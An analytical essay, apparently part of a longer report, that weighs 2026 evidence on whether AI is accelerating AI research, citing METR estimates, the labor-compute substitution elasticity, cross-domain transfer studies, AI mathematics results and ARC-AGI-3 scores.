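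METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone, which is 80% of the way from 1 to 1.9. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3.

The guess about AI's share is the weakest part of this estimate. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR inferred the cause of the faster trend.

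Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. In April the company put AI's contribution well short of a doubling and said it was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Its public August report said that AI made its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in the private version of that report. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

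Researchers' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said the company's staff survey deserved little weight, partly because of this kind of problem and partly because of the survey's sample size and wording.

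A randomized experiment can show that a newer model caused a speed-up, which a trend line cannot. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model caused a 1.8-fold speed-up. But AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to check, as they are here, so AI research as a whole has probably sped up by less.

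### A step or an acceleration?

A rate of 1.9 could describe a curve that bends upward, or a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump, because the rate changes little apart from a jump with Mythos, a new tier of model. The company's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because their scores continue to rise quickly after the jump.

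AI capability may have both jumped at Mythos and grown faster afterward. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user replotted the data and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. Anthropic's researchers couldn't use Mythos until it existed, so its help can't explain the jump, although earlier models may have contributed. Its help could explain the steeper slope, but dprkay expects a long delay between a model's arrival and its effect on later ones.

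Neither the jump nor the acceleration is large by the standard of past technologies. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. After a year at the faster rate, Anthropic's models were about a year ahead of the old trend, while AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial only when it is ten years ahead. On Epoch's own index, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. That record was five points above the previous high, or about four months of progress.

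However, the measure in years can miss a sudden change in rate, such as an overnight doubling. It is too early to tell from scores alone whether the rate rose once, around the end of 2025, or is still rising.

A faster rate of progress also doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup. The growth rate of Epoch's index had already about doubled in early 2024, when AI was contributing little to research. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, attributes a similar speedup in time horizons to the growth of reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly because it had used so little computing power before. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the budget. METR's latest doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown yet. This could be because of AI-run research, or because the rapid growth of reinforcement learning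 has lasted longer than predicted.

### Can research labor replace computing power?

Whether the loop can keep accelerating depends partly on how well almost unlimited AI research labor can substitute for additional chips. Whitfill and Wu study this using the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labor can largely make up for scarce computing power, for example through better-designed experiments. If σ is below 1, research eventually stalls without more computing power, however many researchers there are.

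Suppose labor and computing power start out equally important, and AI then multiplies the labor by 100:

| σ | Effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0 | No change |

At σ = 0.5, even infinite labor would only double the effort.

The value of σ decides whether a software-only explosion is plausible. If σ is above 1, the exponent r in the growth equation is still 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2, and each doubling is shorter than the last. If σ is below 1, extra labor eventually adds nothing, so λ drops out and r falls to 1 − β, or 0.6. Each doubling then takes 32% longer than the last, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible,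 since a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

The estimate of σ is based on how companies' purchases change with prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, companies should respond by buying far more of it per researcher. The data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

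The first specification counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, companies use about six times as much computing power per researcher when its price halves relative to wages. Labor and computing power are then strong substitutes, and a software-only explosion looks at least possible.

The second specification counts only experiments near the scale of the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power, so its price has risen faster than wages even though computing power has become cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers can't do without them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional labor is useless without more experiments.

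The two specifications therefore lead to opposite interpretations of the same purchases, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They note that this amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate should have stayed about the same when they added the size of training runs to the calculation, but it did not.

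The 2026 data rule out little. If AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, more labor must help even without more experiments, unless AI has also made experiments cheaper or more informative. But the speed-up is compatible with a σ of 0.5, so the pace of progress could have a ceiling not far above its current level. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

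In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that an explosion not stopped by any bottleneck would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Lifland and colleagues applied a newer toy model of Davidson's to METR's figures. It predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only on the assumption that software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether they can.

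*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* argues that better evidence has to come from experiments. A direct experiment would give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and AI help and compare their progress, whereas METR's pilot varied only the AI model. Labor would be a good substitute for computing power if teams with a tenth of the computing power almost kept up once they had more AI help, but not if the extra help made no difference. The teams would also have to test their discoveries at full scale, since methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones.

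### Seed AI or gradual automation?

Thousands of agents write software and run experiments for people who choose the goals. This has little in common with the single self-rewriting program imagined in 2008. The agents' work produces a successor, so the improvement loop exists in the broad sense, but each generation is slow because training still takes weeks or months. No company has pulled far ahead. Eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2's score.

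Christiano's expectation that AI would gradually take over research fits much better, since the speed-up arrived while AI was still clearly worse than people at important parts of the job. When the reproduction number k is below 1, the loop multiplies human progress by 1/(1−k), so a speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a k of about 0.4. Lifland and colleagues use a speed-up of 1.2 for May, which gives a k of about 0.17. These values are very rough, but they suggest that k is rising toward 1 rather than jumping past it.

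The increase has been steep, though. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues, some of whom worked on *AI 2027*, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. They now expect an AI researcher better than the best human teams to arrive in 2027. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so their new forecast doesn't independently support METR's figures.

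Gradual automation could still lead to an abrupt change. Suppose choosing ideas and judging results takes 30% of the time in a research project, and AI can't do either. Even if AI made everything else instantaneous, research would go only 3.3 times faster. A model that acquired good judgment would remove that limit, and progress could suddenly become many times faster even though nothing else had changed. Developers can train models directly on whether code runs or fails, but they have no comparable signal for whether a research idea is promising. Such a jump would therefore depend on whether skills learned from easily checked work carry over to work that is hard to check.

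## What do they show about abilities spreading beyond training?

Developers give language models a lot of training in mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. If those fields share core thinking skills with others, this training should also help with tasks such as planning or logic puzzles. Researchers can test this by giving a model extra training in one field and measuring how its performance changes in others.

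When extra training improves a model's results in an "untrained" field, the model may have learned something new that carries over, or it may have become better at using what it already knew. Pre-training exposes a model to text from almost every field, so "untrained" means only that the extra training left the field out.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

How a model is trained on one subject affects its abilities in others. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching right answers on its own. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares models trained on mathematics by each method, testing them on science questions, programming, planning, logical deduction, conversation and following instructions. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better outside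 mathematics, while the fine-tuned ones often lost earlier abilities.

Part of this advantage comes from forgetting less. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone kept models' other skills in better balance, but produced limited gains outside mathematics.

The clearest negative result is in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved models on new mathematics tests, from school exercises to competition problems, but only marginally improved them at writing code and answering science questions. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house.

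Results also depend on the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on identical mathematics data. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Adding code to Qwen3's training improved its coding but brought no general improvement. If the mathematics data had taught both models the same general skills, their other scores should have moved in the same direction.

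*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports some of the largest gains across fields. Its researchers trained models on one category of puzzle and tested them on categories left out of training, with three runs for each comparison. Training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8% and scores on "cognition" tasks by 13.1%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to satisfy several constraints at once. But the models remained poor at the games, which makes it less likely that they learned a powerful new skill there and applied it to algebra.

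*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* offers another explanation. In that 2025 study, training in other fields improved models' results in mathematics, programming and science, but hardly helped with logic, simulation and work with tables. The researchers think pre-training had covered the first three much more thoroughly, so practice in almost any field could bring out what the models already knew. Even in mathematics and programming, most of the improvement was on easier tests.

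Training on everyday requests can have a similar effect. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models practiced on chat prompts while a second model scored their answers. These models improved at mathematics and code almost as much as models that had practiced on mathematics. Chat prompts seem unlikely to teach that much mathematics, so the training probably brought out ability the models already had.

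These experiments were small. The models in *Where and What to Reward?* had about three to eight billion weights, and each training run used the equivalent of about a day on one chip. A shared core might appear only with far more training.

A larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, shows wider transfer, though within a single field. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares the model before and after reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written programming tasks. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on six outside programming tests, four of which came out after the researchers had collected the training data. The largest gain was on a test of software projects lasting several hours, longer than anything in the training, but it reflects only four more tasks solved, from 1 of 20 to 5.

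These experiments support a weak version of the shared-core premise, in which some training carries over, mostly to nearby tasks and to fields the model already knows well. None shows a model suddenly mastering many unfamiliar fields.

### What the 2026 mathematics results show

According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school math competition in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and then a Millennium Prize Problem, which carries a $1 million prize.

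This progress was extremely fast, but it had recognizable intermediate stages. It looks more like an accelerating curve than a single jump from incompetence to mastery, although one observation a year is too few to rule out smaller jumps.

The Millennium Prize result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's agents proved that solutions to the equations can "blow up", or break down after a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the company had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics.

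OpenAI's accounts mostly point to general models rather than systems built only for mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Erdős posed in 1946, and BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* reports that the company called it a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and also led on tests of computer use and cybersecurity. The Navier–Stokes proof came from an unreleased model that OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes as significantly more capable than Astra. That suggests the unreleased model is a successor to the company's general models, though it may also have had extra training in mathematics.

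A "general-purpose" model can be used for many kinds of tasks, but it may still have had enormous amounts of practice in mathematics. The results show that one model can combine research-level mathematics with many other skills, and that training in mathematics can generalize to problems no human has solved. They don't show that the mathematical ability came from training in other fields, or that it improved performance in those fields.

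The amount of computation also matters. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which produced 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 88 hours. In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Patel compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says reasoning models do better on basically any reasoning test when they think longer. He adds that many agents working in parallel can do more thinking without making people wait years for an answer.

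Some of the apparent jump in mathematical ability may therefore come from a much larger search, but not all of it can, since a weak model could generate 130 billion tokens without proving anything. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a "step change in performance of our internal model" had encouraged it to make the attempt.

There is also a dispute about how independently the agents found the method. Willison reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had made a breakthrough on related problems in August. Buckmaster says information about their work had reached OpenAI before the company's first prompt. OpenAI denies having seen the work, according to Live Science. If the agents had a hint about the approach, the proof would be weaker evidence that they could find one themselves.

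### ARC-AGI-3

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, shows how unevenly ability can spread. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. In July the model scored less than 8% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that people can solve completely.

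ARC-AGI-3 is the latest in a series of tests that Chollet devised to measure how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks. In each game, the AI sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and a list of the actions it can take. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the score as a comparison between the number of actions an AI needs and the number people need when they first see the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

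Scores on games that the test's organizers have not published rose very quickly in 2026:

| Best verified score at launch, or model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Best frontier model, March | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first two scores come from Zeng and colleagues, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz quotes the organizers' figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that model's perfect score on the adapted setup.

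The difference between the two columns can't come from training, because the same model produced both scores. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories so that the model can keep using them. In ARC Prize's results, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% on the adapted one at maximum reasoning effort. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% and 98.4%.

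So the setup alone accounted for between 36 and 60 points at those two levels of effort. The adapted setup isn't obviously unfair, since people who play the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A low score on the standard setup may therefore reflect poor memory as much as poor reasoning.

People can supply more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the published games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. The model evidently had most of the necessary skills but didn't combine them effectively without help. This resembles the version of the 100-field example in which a system can't use the skills it has accumulated until it gains one missing component, except that here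 people supplied the component.

The Schema result probably overstates how well the method would work on new games. Its designers could study the published games, and they reran any game with a low score using a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Improvements of this kind don't always carry over to new games. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which language models revised the software around an AI agent. The revisions helped on the games the models had worked with, but on other games the average gain was 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4).

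Better setups don't explain most of the improvement between July and September. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's scores by preserving its reasoning and compressing its history, the same two changes the adapted setup makes. Its higher July score was 13.33%, on published games, and tripling that would give only 40%. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a similar setup, so the model itself must be much better at these games than GPT-5.6.

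It is unclear how much of that gain is transfer. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is what a general method of learning would look like, but a model could also acquire such a method by practicing on thousands of similar games, which developers can easily generate. OpenAI published its analysis of the benchmark five weeks before Astra's results, so it was paying attention to the benchmark, but this doesn't show that it trained Astra on such games.

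In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. The best test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training included puzzle games, then compare them on ARC-AGI-3 and on unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like it.

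Astra's gains elsewhere were uneven. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, it scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain is much smaller than the one on ARC-AGI-3, though points on different tests aren't directly comparable. If a shared core had suddenly appeared, the gains should have been large in many fields at about the same time, except where the model already did well or lacked other skills it needed.

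*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that one missing component explains the scores. Frieder's system ran an openly available model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It learned each game by testing guesses and saving confirmed rules in files, without any training on the test games. One version also used weights trained by reinforcement learning on records the system had produced. Frieder attributes the performance to many complementary design and training choices.

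The scores may also make progress look more abrupt than it was. ARC Prize lists four abilities that the games test: exploring, modeling the game, setting a goal, and planning. As a toy model, suppose that the four abilities are independent and equally reliable, and that the score is the chance that all four work. The four scores on the standard setup would then correspond to reliabilities of about 27%, 53%, 89% and 92%. The score rose by 7 points from March to July and by 55 from July to September, while the reliability of each ability rose by 26 points and then by 36. These reliabilities are only illustrative, because real scores measure efficiency and the four abilities surely aren't independent. Even in this model, progress was faster after July than before.

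### Patel's argument from mathematics to AI research

Patel thinks the progress in mathematics previews what will happen in AI research. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel starts from the kind of mathematics that AI does best, which takes great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields. He argues that much of AI research works the same way. His example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Many researchers had already recognized the value of attention, a way of passing information across long sequences. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, says someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

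Patel also considers Ord's objection that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence it can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. He adds that the limitation matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want new concepts and theories, while AI companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient or models more capable. AI that could work through thousands of possible improvements would be very valuable to them even if it produced no new theory.

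This is mostly an argument from similarity. Developers could train models on AI research directly and get the same kind of progress, so the argument doesn't depend on skill at mathematics spreading to AI research. If Patel is right, narrow skill at AI research could come first, and self-modification would then account for most of the spread of AI's abilities to other fields.

The comparison is weaker where checking a result takes a lot of time or compute. Formalizing and verifying the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours after the agents found it, but testing a new training method may require a large training run. In Epoch AI's test, models achieved only a small part of the human method's gain, which is also evidence against an imminent breakthrough.

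In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says he has argued for the past year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI researchers, whether human or artificial, overcoming these learning limitations.

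### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. Most tests of AI research use checkable tasks, so a model's scores can keep rising without the model improving as much at choosing questions or judging whether a result matters.

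Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Patel mainly about which kind of work limits AI research. The progress in mathematics is a good guide if researchers mostly search for methods that improve a measurable score, but a poor one if the hard part is deciding which problems to pursue and which results to trust. They base their view partly on the evaluation in which expert reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents had written.

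That evaluation is decent evidence of a gap but can't show that the gap is growing, because it tested agents at only one time. METR's November report found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the gap could still be growing. For example, if success rises from 20% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 20% on open-ended ones, both rates quadruple while the gap grows from 15 to 60 percentage points.

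A lasting gap would count against the version of the generalization account in which many fields need similar amounts of the same core. Open-ended work might need much more of that core, or separate skills that practice on checkable problems doesn't teach. Developers may be able to train some of those skills directly. *Where and What to Reward?* recommends using open-ended prompts and a model that scores the answers, because this improved performance on both kinds of task. But the experiments covered single replies, which are very different from six days of independent research.

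Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations as models improve. If a model trained mainly on checkable problems suddenly started producing good open-ended research, that would be much stronger evidence for the generalization account than another record in mathematics. If models improved at open-ended work only as fast as developers found ways to train for it, progress could still be rapid, but it would depend on developers training models for each new kind of work.
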